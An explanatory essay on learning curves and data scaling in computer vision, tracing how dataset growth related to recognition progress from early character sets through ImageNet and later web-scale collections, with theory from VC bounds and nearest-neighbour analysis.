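# Did Data Scale Predict Progress in Computer Vision Before the Scaling Laws Were Measured?

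## What it means for data scale to predict progress in vision

Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images. One of its oldest problems is object recognition, which means naming and locating the things in a picture. Most recognition programs learn from examples. Researchers collect images, attach labels such as "cat" or "bus", and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. These collections have grown from a few hundred handwritten characters around 1960 to 100 billion captioned web images in 2025, and recognition has improved enormously over the same period. Since 2017 researchers have published formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a program's error to the amount of data it learned from. It is harder to say whether someone in 2000 or 2010, with only the evidence available then, could have used the growth of image collections to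 predict the gains in recognition.

Dataset growth is fairly easy to forecast because collecting and labelling images has a known cost. New methods are harder to forecast because, as Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, advances in model design "often depend on unreliable epiphany". If error falls with data in a regular way, forecasters can use an estimate of how many images people will collect to estimate how well programs will recognise objects.

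### Tasks and scores

Image classification means identifying which category of object an image shows. Object detection means finding every object of certain categories and drawing a box around each one. For both tasks, researchers fit a program to training images and score it on separate test images, because a program can get its training images right by memorising them.

Before about 2012, image classifiers usually worked on hand-designed features, which are numbers that a fixed recipe computes from the image, such as counts of edge directions in small patches. Deep neural networks, which chain many layers of adjustable arithmetic, instead learn their features from the training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) dates the turning point to 2012, when large deep networks arrived in the annual contest that had become the field's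 standard test.

That contest uses 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Top-1 error is the share of test images on which the program's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share on which its first five guesses are all wrong. The organisers allowed five guesses because each image has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine from the image which one the annotator chose. Detection needs a score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. Precision is the share of the program's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over levels of recall, and it ranges from 0 to 100%.

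### Learning curves and their shapes

A learning curve plots error or accuracy against n, the number of training images. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) formally defines it for a fixed learning method and a fixed source of data, with the error averaged over many possible training sets of each size. Much of the neural-network literature also uses "learning curve" for plots of error against training time.

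The shape that matters most here is the power law:

error = a + b × n^(−β)

The error floor, a, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The constant b sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent, β, sets how fast the error falls. A tenfold increase in n multiplies the error above the floor, b × n^(−β), by 10^(−β). For β = 0.30 this factor is 0.50, so every tenfold increase in data halves the error above the floor. For β = 0.10 the factor is 0.79, and for β = 0.50 it is 0.32. When the floor is zero, the curve is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

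A classifier with 40% error at 1,000 images, an exponent of 0.30 and no floor would have about 20% error at 10,000 images, 10% at 100,000 and 5% at 1 million. The first 9,000 extra images would remove 20 percentage points of error, and the last 900,000 would remove five. If 5 of the original 40 points were floor, only the other 35 would shrink. The error at the same three sizes would then fall to 22.5%, 13.8% and 9.4%, and no amount of the same kind of data would bring it below 5%. Wrong labels and ambiguous images both contribute to a floor. In the ImageNet contest, the share from wrong labels is probably small, since Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five mistakes.

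The formula also fails for very small datasets, where a program does little better than guess. Hestness and colleagues therefore divide a typical curve into a small-data region, a power-law region and a region where irreducible error dominates.

In a log-linear relation, accuracy rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in data. A classifier that starts at the same 40% error and gains 5 points per tenfold increase reaches 35%, 30% and 25% error at the three larger sizes. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) made a well-known claim of this form about vision in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They reported that performance on several tasks rose with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data, up to 300 million images. Pretraining means training a network on one large dataset before adapting it to another task. A logarithm may describe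 performance well over such a range, but it cannot hold indefinitely, as Viering and Loog point out, because accuracy and average precision cannot exceed 100%. The example curve would reach zero error at 100 billion images and go negative after that.

Saturation is the point past which more data brings no measurable gain for a given model, and where it falls depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained the same network design on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs while holding the total amount of training constant. The error on ImageNet categories fell from 29.6% to 25.6%, and then only to 24.9%, which looked close to saturation. On a task of guessing where in the world a photograph of household items came from, the error fell from 64.6% to 59.1% to 53.7%. This looked log-linear,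 with nearly equal drops for each tenfold increase in data.

### Why a short curve says little about a distant size

These shapes are hard to tell apart over a tenfold range of dataset sizes. A researcher with 10,000 labelled images might measure a classifier's error at three dataset sizes up to that limit. All three curves below pass through 40% error at 1,000 images and 22.5% at 10,000.

| Curve | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
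|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, β = 0.25, no floor | 40% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Power law, β = 0.30, 5% floor | 40% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Log-linear, 17.5 points per tenfold | 40% | 31.3% | 22.5% | 5.0% | below zero |

Within the measured range, the three curves differ by at most about 1.5 points. With 1,000 test images, chance typically moves a measured error near 30% by about 1.4 points in either direction, so the researcher could not safely choose between the curves. At ten times the largest measured amount of data, the log-linear curve predicts less than half the error that either of the other two does. At a hundred times, it predicts a negative error, which is impossible.

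The two power laws in the table also show that the fitted exponent depends on the floor. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent smaller, and the error can be much larger than the gap between 0.25 and 0.30. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), this omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

Real image data behave the same way. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) pretrained a network on a Google collection of 300 million images, then measured its ImageNet error when given ten labelled examples per category. They plotted that error against the number of training examples the network had processed, counting repeats. Power laws with exponents anywhere from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the points up to 500 million examples almost equally well, with 0.24 the closest. But an exponent of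 0.40 fitted better between 1 and 2 billion examples, where the points had not been used in the fit. A tenfold increase in examples leaves 58% of the error above the floor if the exponent is 0.24, and 40% if it is 0.40.

More careful curve fitting does not remove the problem either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) built an artificial set of training runs and searched for every power law that fitted it within 1% of the best possible fit. Two of these curves, extended to 300 times the measured range, gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75 for the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach a given score. An artificial example can't show how common such differences are, but on four published series of real runs they found 14-fold to 146-fold differences among curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit.

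These problems get worse the further a forecast extends beyond the measured range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how uncertainty in the exponent makes a forecast more uncertain as logarithmic distance from that range grows. If the exponent is off by 0.05, the predicted error above the floor is wrong by about 12% at ten times the data in the measured range, and by about 41% at a thousand times. Data grew about 30,000-fold, or four and a half factors of ten, from the 10,000 images of a good collection in the early 2000s to the 300 million of 2017.

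### Direction, rate and level

The statement that data scale predicts progress can therefore mean three things of very different strength. A prediction of direction is that more data will help. A prediction of rate is how much each tenfold increase will help, for instance by halving the error. A prediction of level is the score at a given untried size, such as 5% error at 1 million images. The important question about any early result is which of these predictions it could have supported at the time.

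The weakest prediction is of direction alone, that more data will reduce error. Even this can be wrong. Viering and Loog collect cases in which a method gets worse with more training data, and a saturated model gains nothing. But a forecaster who knows only the direction cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.05 from one of 0.50. A hundredfold increase in images removes about a fifth of the error above the floor with the smaller exponent and nine-tenths with the larger. Spending on a large collection would make sense with the larger exponent but perhaps not with the smaller.

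Predicting a rate of improvement requires a value for β and some idea of the floor. The prediction can stay correct after a change of method that makes a prediction of level wrong. In their tests, Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not appear to change its exponent. If that holds generally, someone could correctly predict the benefit of each tenfold increase in data and still misjudge every actual score.

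A level prediction needs a, b and β together, and it holds only for a fixed method and a fixed source of data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes power laws as regular only within a single family of network designs. Different methods have different curves, and the curves can cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of two standard classifiers, logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 datasets. The curves crossed in 15 of them, with the simpler logistic regression ahead on small training sets and the trees ahead on large ones. Changing the kind of image can also move the curve. The exponent depends on the error measure too. With the same networks and images, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5.

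This restriction matters for forecasts of a whole field because progress in vision means the best result that anyone gets with any method. The historical record therefore combines gains from more data with gains from better methods. A forecaster in 2000 who had a perfect learning curve for the best method of the day could have predicted how well that method would do with a million images. As a forecast for the field, this would have been cautious, since researchers could switch to a better method, and the curve would not have shown how much better. Sun and colleagues observed in 2017 that networks had grown much deeper since 2012, while the largest training set in common use had stayed at about 1 million images. A formula with n as its only variable predicts no change over such a period.

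### When a fitted curve counts as a scaling law

In loose usage, a scaling law is any regular relation between scale and performance; Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, speaks of "predictable relations". In the stricter, formal sense, it is a fitted formula for performance as a function of data, model size or compute. Its measurements span several orders of magnitude, and researchers have tested it by extrapolation, fitting it on smaller runs and checking it against larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise puts prediction above elegance, defining a useful law as the one that predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions.

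Two recent image studies show what the standard requires. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) fitted a power law to networks trained on satellite datasets of three sizes, between 5,000 and 1 million images, after excluding some runs in which training had failed. The points lay close to a line, but according to the paper, further measurements are needed to distinguish "a true scaling law" from "a local fit". *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) includes the test missing from the first study. It fitted several formulas to low-compute runs only and scored them on the rest. For ImageNet, a formula that accounts for limited data missed the low-compute runs by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 for one based on compute alone. On the larger runs both missed by about 4.2 points, so the closer fit barely improved prediction.

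The usual dividing line for natural images, meaning ordinary photographs as opposed to scanned characters, is late 2017, when systematic measurement began. Extrapolation was much older. In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used a power law with a floor to forecast a network's error on 60,000 handwritten digits. Sun and colleagues made their log-linear claim in July 2017, but they based it on the look of the plots and did not compare it with other formulas. In December Hestness and colleagues published power-law fits for ImageNet classification alongside similar fits for language and speech. Those fits did not meet the full standard either. Viering and Loog complain that the paper considered no competing formulas and did not analyse how good the fits were. Rigour came gradually, and in 2022 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could still write that tests by extrapolation were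 often missing from the literature.

### From hundreds of characters to billions of images

The collections that matter for this history span more than eight orders of magnitude.

| Collection | Date | Approximate size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early character-recognition sets | around 1960 | hundreds of characters | by hand |
| Handwritten digits at Bell Labs | 1993 | 60,000 | by hand |
| Caltech 101 | 2004 | 1,500 to 3,000 training images in common use | by hand |
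| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million, at 32 × 32 pixels | from search queries, unchecked |
| PASCAL VOC | 2012 | 22,000 | by hand |
| ImageNet contest training set | 2012 | 1.28 million | checked by hand |
| Full ImageNet | 2014 | 14 million | checked by hand |
| JFT-300M (Google, private) | 2017 | 300 million | automatic, about 20% wrong |
| JFT-3B (Google, private) | 2021 | nearly 3 billion | semi-automatic |
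| WebLI-100B (Google) | 2025 | 100 billion | text from web pages |

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used JFT-3B as its training data, and Wang and colleagues built WebLI-100B. Dataset sizes did not grow steadily over time. Tiny Images, from 2008, was about sixty times larger than the ImageNet training set that dominated the field four years later, but its pictures were thumbnails and many of its labels were wrong. A forecaster in 2010 who wanted to extrapolate "dataset size" would first have had to decide whether to count thumbnails from search engines or photographs that people had checked. The two series differed in size by more than a factor of ten, and a learning curve measured on one kind of data might not hold for the other.

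## What researchers expected of larger datasets, and how firmly

Before 2017, vision researchers often wrote about what larger image collections would do for recognition, but they committed themselves to very different degrees. A belief is an opinion about what will help. A bet is money or years of work spent on that opinion, and it can be sensible even when success seems unlikely, if the payoff is large enough. A forecast names an outcome that others can check later, such as a score on a known test. Only a numerical forecast could show that a researcher had a rate or a level in mind, and such forecasts are rare.

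### A commonplace by 2006

*Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the image collections then in use. Its thirteen authors came from several leading vision groups in the United States and Europe. They compared about a dozen published methods on Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, and plotted accuracy against the number of training images per category, up to 50. Performance improved "as expected" with more images, and they listed this among several conclusions that were not very surprising. They gave no rate of improvement and did not extrapolate the curves.

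The same comparison showed a much larger gain without any change in the dataset. Accuracy on Caltech 101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Ponce and colleagues were wary of this gain too, because the three best methods were nearly tied despite modelling objects in completely different ways, and because researchers had had years to tune their programs to a public dataset. Still, extrapolating the learning curve of the 2004 method would have missed most of the improvement.

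Their main complaint about existing collections was lack of variety. Objects in Caltech 101 were centred in the picture and similar in size, with little clutter around them. When Antonio Torralba averaged the images in each category pixel by pixel, many of the objects were still recognisable. The 2005 PASCAL VOC contest had used two test sets, one from the same sources as the training images and one from new sources, and programs did clearly worse on the new one. On the easier set, the background alone was often enough to identify the category. Any forecast based on n, the number of images, leaves out how much the images differ from each other.

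Ponce and colleagues wanted the field to prioritize large and varied labelled collections. They expected some of the labels to be wrong, but added in a footnote that "scale will probably rescue us". They also admitted that the choice of categories could make a recognition problem easier or harder in ways nobody knew how to model. Without such a model, they could not have predicted how well a system would perform on a new collection.

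### The numbers came from language

In the 2000s, the best measurements available to people who argued for larger datasets came from text. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text provides training examples for this task without hand labelling, because the writer has already picked the right word. Earlier studies had used less than 1 million words. Banko and Brill trained four simple learning methods on up to 1 billion and tested them on newspaper articles. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose roughly log-linearly with the amount of training text, and none of the methods was close to levelling off at 1 million words.

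Banko and Brill would have underestimated the value of more data if they had stopped at 1 million words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they first plotted one method's accuracy up to that size. The curve seemed to flatten, and they remarked that a reader might expect only minor gains from more text, but accuracy kept rising up to 1 billion words. The ranking of the methods also changed. A trivial program that only counted neighbouring words was among the best at 1 million words and the worst at 1 billion.

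Banko and Brill also read a sample of the errors that one method still made after 1 billion words. They judged that 57% involved informative words missing from the training text, which more text might fix, and that another 42% involved sentences the program's features could not resolve however much text it had. That 42% amounts to an estimate of the error floor, as a share of the remaining errors, made by inspection without curve fitting.

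The rate of improvement varied a lot even within this narrow task. According to Banko and Brill, a thousandfold increase in text cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and the error on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. If the error floor is zero, these figures imply exponents of about 0.16 and 0.09. The exponents for two pairs of English words differ by nearly a factor of two, so a vision researcher could not use either to predict the exponent for photographs.

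Banko and Brill proposed that their field put more effort into larger labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. One reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), tested this on a simpler problem, estimating how often individual words occur. Many estimates stabilized within 1 billion words, but some did not.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the best-known version of the argument. They wrote that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less, but did not cite Banko and Brill. Their main evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation, where programs had come to rely on huge tables of recorded word sequences. Their example from images was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It worked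 poorly with thousands of photographs but quite well with millions.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" suggested that many tasks have "a threshold of sufficient data", and that "a billion or so examples" would often be enough. It did not tie that number to any particular task or score. A threshold also differs from a log-linear curve, because it implies poor results below a certain amount of data and good results above it, whereas Banko and Brill had found steady gains across the whole range. A vision researcher who read both papers would have had good reason to collect more images, but no way to calculate what a tenfold increase would bring.

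It was also unclear whether the argument applied to object recognition. Short word sequences recur exactly, so a program can store them, but two photographs of a dog almost never share the same pixels. Halevy and colleagues anticipated this objection, conceding that the number of possible photographs is enormous but arguing that people care about only a finite number of distinctions between them. They did not estimate how many images would cover those distinctions for object categories.

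They advised researchers to use data that already existed in large amounts, such as web pages and translations, instead of hoping for annotations that did not exist. This advice did not favour hand-labelled photographs either. Within a week, The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009) listed responses, one of them openly hostile. These largely concerned text and meaning, so they did little to settle the question for images.

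### ImageNet as a bet

In the same year, a group at Princeton took the opposite course and paid for labels. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) presented 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories and planned to reach about 50 million. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal".

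Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, had earlier worked on learning new categories from a handful of images. In *Where have we been?*, a talk about the project's history, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) described a change of focus from modelling to "Lots of data". Their reasoning was that a flexible program trained on few images overfits, meaning that it learns incidental features of those images, such as a typical background, and then fails on new ones. A more rigid program avoids this but cannot represent all the ways a chair or a dog may look. With many more images, researchers can use a flexible program with less risk of overfitting. Li and Deng also appealed to the way children learn to see. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* gives the same motive for the project's emphasis on scale.

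This argument gives good reason to expect that more data would improve results, but it doesn't determine the exponent, which describes how quickly they would improve as the dataset grows. It also explains why small experiments could understate the value of data, since a program rigid enough to work on a small dataset may be unable to use a large one.

Some other groups put their labelling effort into detail. LabelMe and Lotus Hill contained tens of thousands of images in which people had traced the outlines of the objects. Li and Deng contrasted this approach with their own, which aimed for scale. Tiny Images was larger, but Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% of its pictures in each category were clean.

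The doubts Li and Deng recounted in the talk were about whether anyone could build the collection. They calculated that checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, three times each at two images a second, would take one person about 19 years without rest. They first tried paying undergraduates. They then considered letting programs help choose the images, but objected that a dataset built by machine "can only match the best algorithms of the time". Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made the work feasible, with about 49,000 workers from 167 countries. None of this shows how many colleagues thought the finished collection would be useless, which would tell us more about what researchers expected of larger datasets.

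The 2009 paper included a small test of whether more images helped. Deng and colleagues took 16 animal categories and classified each test photograph by comparing small patches of it with patches from the training images. The method did significantly better with all the available images than with 100 per category. Mammal categories averaged 737 images, so the full set was about seven times as large. Because the test compared only two dataset sizes, it could show whether more images helped but not how the benefit changed as the dataset grew.

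The experiment also gave advocates of better features evidence for their view. With only 100 images per category, the patch method beat a cruder method that compared whole 32 × 32 thumbnails and had access to all the images. In this case, detailed features and full-resolution pictures helped more than a sevenfold increase in data did.

Deng and colleagues wrote that they hoped ImageNet would offer "unparalleled opportunities" to researchers. They aimed to expand the collection to around 50 million images within two years, but did not predict what accuracy that would bring. By 2012 ImageNet had about 15 million images, less than a third of the plan, even though dataset size is supposed to be the easy part of a forecast based on data.

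### What the AlexNet paper claimed

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network now known as AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on graphics processors (GPUs) and wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

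Krizhevsky and colleagues had specific reasons to expect this. Their network had 60 million parameters. Choosing the right label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training images supplied about 12 million bits, or one for every five parameters. They reported that this was not enough to prevent considerable overfitting. To reduce it, they had to add shifted and mirrored copies of each image to the training set and switch off random parts of the network during training. Larger networks also seemed to help. A version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, trained on one GPU instead of two, had a top-1 error 1.7 percentage points higher.

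They predicted that accuracy would rise, which later researchers could check, but not when or by how much. They also attributed the expected gain to two causes together, more computing power and larger datasets. If results improved after both had grown, the prediction would be correct whether data had contributed most of the gain or very little of it.

Krizhevsky and colleagues were optimistic about larger datasets, but they also argued for a particular kind of model. Object recognition is so complex, they wrote, that even ImageNet could not fully specify the problem, so a model needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. They built some of this knowledge into their network by designing it on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern useful in one part of an image is useful elsewhere.

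### What the doubters doubted

Few of the sceptics denied that more images would help. They thought something else mattered more, or that labelled photographs were the wrong kind of data. Parikh and Zitnick (2010), for example, argued that features, more than the amount of data, explained why people recognised objects better than machines did.

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the vision researcher Andrej Karpathy made a forecast that can be checked against later results. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The best program at the time was about 80% accurate. Karpathy labelled 400 of the images himself and got about 94% right. He expected that it would be hard for programs to pass 80%, but thought that they might reach 85 to 90%, "depending on how wrong I am about the lack of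 training data".

He gave no date, but the range is clear enough to check. In 2015 he added a note that the prediction was "way off", because the best programs had reached 95% accuracy. Their 5% error rate was half the lowest rate he had predicted.

Karpathy had named a shortage of data as the obstacle, so this result does not show that he doubted the value of data. After looking up the training images nearest to various test images, he concluded that 50,000 examples could not cover everything in the test set. He had forecast the level of performance on a fixed dataset. The benchmark still had the same 50,000 training images in 2015, so the improvement that overturned his forecast came mainly from better methods.

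In any case, the figures in his post would not have helped him estimate the effect of data. They showed how the leading method's accuracy changed with its features, from 70% with one random choice of image patterns to 80% with 4,000 patterns learned from the images, and he had no learning curve against n.

Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, was much more pessimistic. The October 2012 post discusses a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, Karpathy wrote, a viewer must work out the room's three-dimensional layout, including its mirrors, know how a scale responds to force, and infer what each person can see and is thinking. He disagreed with people who argued that much more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough. He thought computers might need embodiment, by which he meant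 years of continuous experience and the ability to act on the world.

Karpathy's post cannot be judged right or wrong as a forecast, because he called the goal "very, very far" away without giving a date or a test for reaching it. He also disagreed with Krizhevsky and colleagues less than it seems. They expected better scores at naming objects, while he was writing about understanding a scene, which the ImageNet contest did not measure, so they could both be right. In their 2017 talk, Li and Deng themselves used a scene of a prank on a weighing scale to illustrate what object recognition leaves out.

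Karpathy was concerned with the kind of data needed, which a count of images doesn't capture. He asked how anyone would collect data that show how a scale works, and expected that getting training data "in the right form" would be as hard as learning from them. On this view, a learning curve based on labelled photographs might be accurate for labelling without measuring any progress toward understanding the joke.

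### The rate was still unknown in 2015

By 2015 deep networks had outperformed earlier methods on the main recognition tests. Few researchers still disputed the value of large training sets, but the size of the benefit was unsettled. In his KDnuggets essay *Do We Need More Training Data or More Complex Models?* (2015), Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning, called it "an open question" how quickly the marginal benefit of data shrinks in deep learning systems. He took it for granted that the benefit did shrink, and wrote that researchers needed a thorough empirical study of how fast.

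He also asked what people should do with a dataset 100 times the size of ImageNet and computers 100 times faster. They might add layers to the network or widen the existing ones, or perhaps they would just need more data. A measured scaling law for data and model size would help answer this question. Lipton posed it as an open problem three years after AlexNet, which suggests that no such law was in common use.

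The table sorts the main statements by what their authors committed themselves to.

| Source | Number attached | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill, 2001 | Measured curves up to 1 billion words, for language only | Measurement, with a proposal to collect more |
| Ponce and colleagues, 2006 | None | Belief about direction |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | "A billion or so" examples, for no particular score | Belief in a threshold |
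| Deng and colleagues, 2009 | 50 million images planned, no accuracy | Bet |
| Karpathy, 2011 | 85 to 90% on CIFAR-10 | Forecast of a level, too low |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | None | Forecast of direction |
| Karpathy, 2012 | None | Belief that data of the usual kind are not enough |

### Hindsight and hope

This evidence may overrepresent researchers whose optimism about data proved right. People still read the ImageNet and AlexNet papers because the projects succeeded, while researchers who relied on larger datasets and failed are harder to find. Later recollections can add to this bias. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep networks, recalls that the field lacked the necessary computers in the 1980s, and the article adds that it also lacked the data. This may well be true, but it does not show what he or anyone else predicted at the time.

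Documents written before the outcome offer some protection against selective memory. In 2009, Deng and colleagues promoted ImageNet for its scale, accuracy, diversity and hierarchy of categories. Li and Deng conceded in 2017 that relatively few researchers had used the hierarchy, and they listed the revival of neural networks among the unexpected outcomes. They were right to emphasize scale, but partly because of a method they had not foreseen. A history written only from memory might have left out the hierarchy.

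The objection is weaker against the claim that researchers correctly expected more data to help. Ponce and colleagues had no single winning project to promote, and they treated the benefit of more training images as too obvious to discuss. Karpathy, who was pessimistic, blamed a lack of data. Agreement between people on different sides is better evidence than a few famous quotations, but it doesn't show what share of the field agreed or how much benefit they expected.

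The other objection is that building a large dataset shows hope and not knowledge, and for ImageNet this seems largely right. A group that gave the project a one-in-five chance of transforming recognition could still have been sensible to build it. Even if training on more images had helped little, the dataset would have been useful for testing other people's programs, which Deng and colleagues gave as one of its purposes. Their comparison of dataset sizes cannot have been the reason for starting, because they ran it on images they had already collected.

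Deng and colleagues aimed for 500 to 1,000 images per category in ImageNet, but they did not derive this target from a measured rate of improvement. They could have done so in principle, since Cortes and colleagues had extrapolated learning curves for handwritten digits as early as 1993. A target based on a learning curve would be better evidence that they knew a larger dataset would help and were not only betting that it would.

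## What learning theory predicted about error and sample size

Viering and Loog trace the theoretical study of learning curves back to at least 1965, long before ImageNet was built. By the 1990s, theorists had derived several formulas for how error should fall as the sample size n grows. Their exponents ranged from 2 down to almost zero, depending on what the theorist assumed about the task.

### Guarantees for the worst case

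The best-known results came from Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the Soviet Union. It describes a program that has a fixed set of candidate rules for labelling images and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The program may pick a bad rule that got the training examples right by luck.

The argument is simplest when the number of candidate rules, K, is finite and one of them is perfect. The learner chooses a rule that labels all n random examples correctly. A rule that errs on a share ε of all images does this with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one rule with an error above ε does it is at most K(1 − ε)^n. Setting this bound to a small value δ and solving for ε shows that the chosen rule's error is at most ln(K/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million rules and a 5% risk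 of failure, 1,000 examples guarantee an error below 1.7%, and 10,000 guarantee one below 0.17%. The bound is inversely proportional to n, which makes it a power law with an exponent of 1.

For infinite sets of rules, VC theory replaces the logarithm of K with the VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the program is. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) summarises the resulting bounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is at most about V/n if some rule is perfect. If none is, the error exceeds that of the best rule by at most about √(V/n). The second bound falls more slowly because the program must compare imperfect rules by their error rates on the examples, and chance shifts those rates by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n.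 Ten times as much data cuts the first bound by 90% and the second by 68%.

These guarantees require the training and test images to be independent draws from the same source, but they hold for any source and any correct labelling. They must therefore cover the hardest possible source, and they give no information when n is smaller than V. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten characters in which networks did well with far fewer examples than weights (adjustable numbers), whose number is a rough stand-in for V. AlexNet had about 50 times as many weights as training images, so by this measure VC theory could not have guaranteed that it would work.

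The bounds also describe only how fast a program approaches the best rule available to it, and that rule may be poor. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) cite a proof that no method is guaranteed to approach the best possible error at any particular rate. For any method and any rate, however slow, the method keeps falling behind that rate on some source of data. A theorist who wanted a rate for object recognition therefore had to assume something about images.

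### Average behaviour, borrowed from physics

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. In the 1980s and 1990s, physicists applied its methods to neural networks, with weights in place of particles. They assumed a very large number of weights and a specific, usually simple, distribution of inputs. These assumptions let them calculate the expected error itself, whereas VC theory gives only an upper limit.

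Cortes, Vapnik and colleagues used these calculations to justify their forecasts for handwritten digits. For tasks that a classifier cannot do perfectly, the calculations gave exponents between 1/2 and 1. Other calculations gave 1/2, 1 or 2, depending on the assumptions, according to the survey by Hestness and colleagues. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which none of the theoretical models explained. They suspected the cause was that their classifier had only 256 inputs. If the pattern held more widely, classifying photographs into 1,000 categories would have a smaller exponent than classifying digits.

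Haussler and colleagues explained why real learning curves could look so different from V/n and √(V/n). The usual proof treats every rule with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε, but many of these rules are much worse, and a few examples can eliminate them. Haussler and colleagues instead grouped the rules into "error shells" by their true error. A shell matters only while it contains enough rules for one to fit the data by luck. When the data eliminate a large shell, the bound on the error can drop suddenly.

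They worked this out for a perceptron, a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. Each weight could only be +1 or −1, and the correct rule was itself such a perceptron. For a large number of weights, N, they proved that the error reaches zero by about 1.448 × N examples, a drop that no single exponent can describe. The older bounds require on the order of N^(3/2) examples. With 10,000 weights, that is roughly a million examples, compared with about 14,500 under the new result.

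The drop disappeared, however, when they changed the task so that the best achievable error was above about 1.2%. Error probably also falls more smoothly for photographs with ambiguous labels, which makes a power law more plausible for them.

The exponent in a bound can also depend on the proof. Haussler and colleagues derived four increasingly refined bounds for the same task, a perceptron with noisy inputs, and got exponents of 1/2, 2/3, about 1 and about 2. The exponent a forecaster took from a published bound might therefore have reflected how careful the mathematics was, rather than how quickly error would fall with more data.

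Their own method required the distribution of inputs, which nobody knew for photographs. They had fully worked out the method only for finite sets of rules, and they called it "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

### How dimension slows learning

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new image with every stored example and copies the label of the most similar one. It has no fixed set of rules to run out of, because each new example refines its answers. With unlimited data, its error is at most twice the lowest that any classifier could reach. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh (1990), in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, worked out how fast it approaches that limit. If d numbers describe each example, then for large n

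error = a + b × n^(−2/d)

where b depends on how the categories overlap. This is the usual power law with a floor, and its exponent is 2/d.

Halving the typical distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a square, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The distance to the nearest stored example therefore shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. If the probability of each category changes smoothly, the extra error is proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks as n^(−2/d).

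| Dimensions, d | Exponent, 2/d | Excess error left after tenfold data | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 32% | 4 times |
| 6.6 | 0.30 | 50% | 10 times |
| 20 | 0.10 | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | 95% | about 10^15 times |

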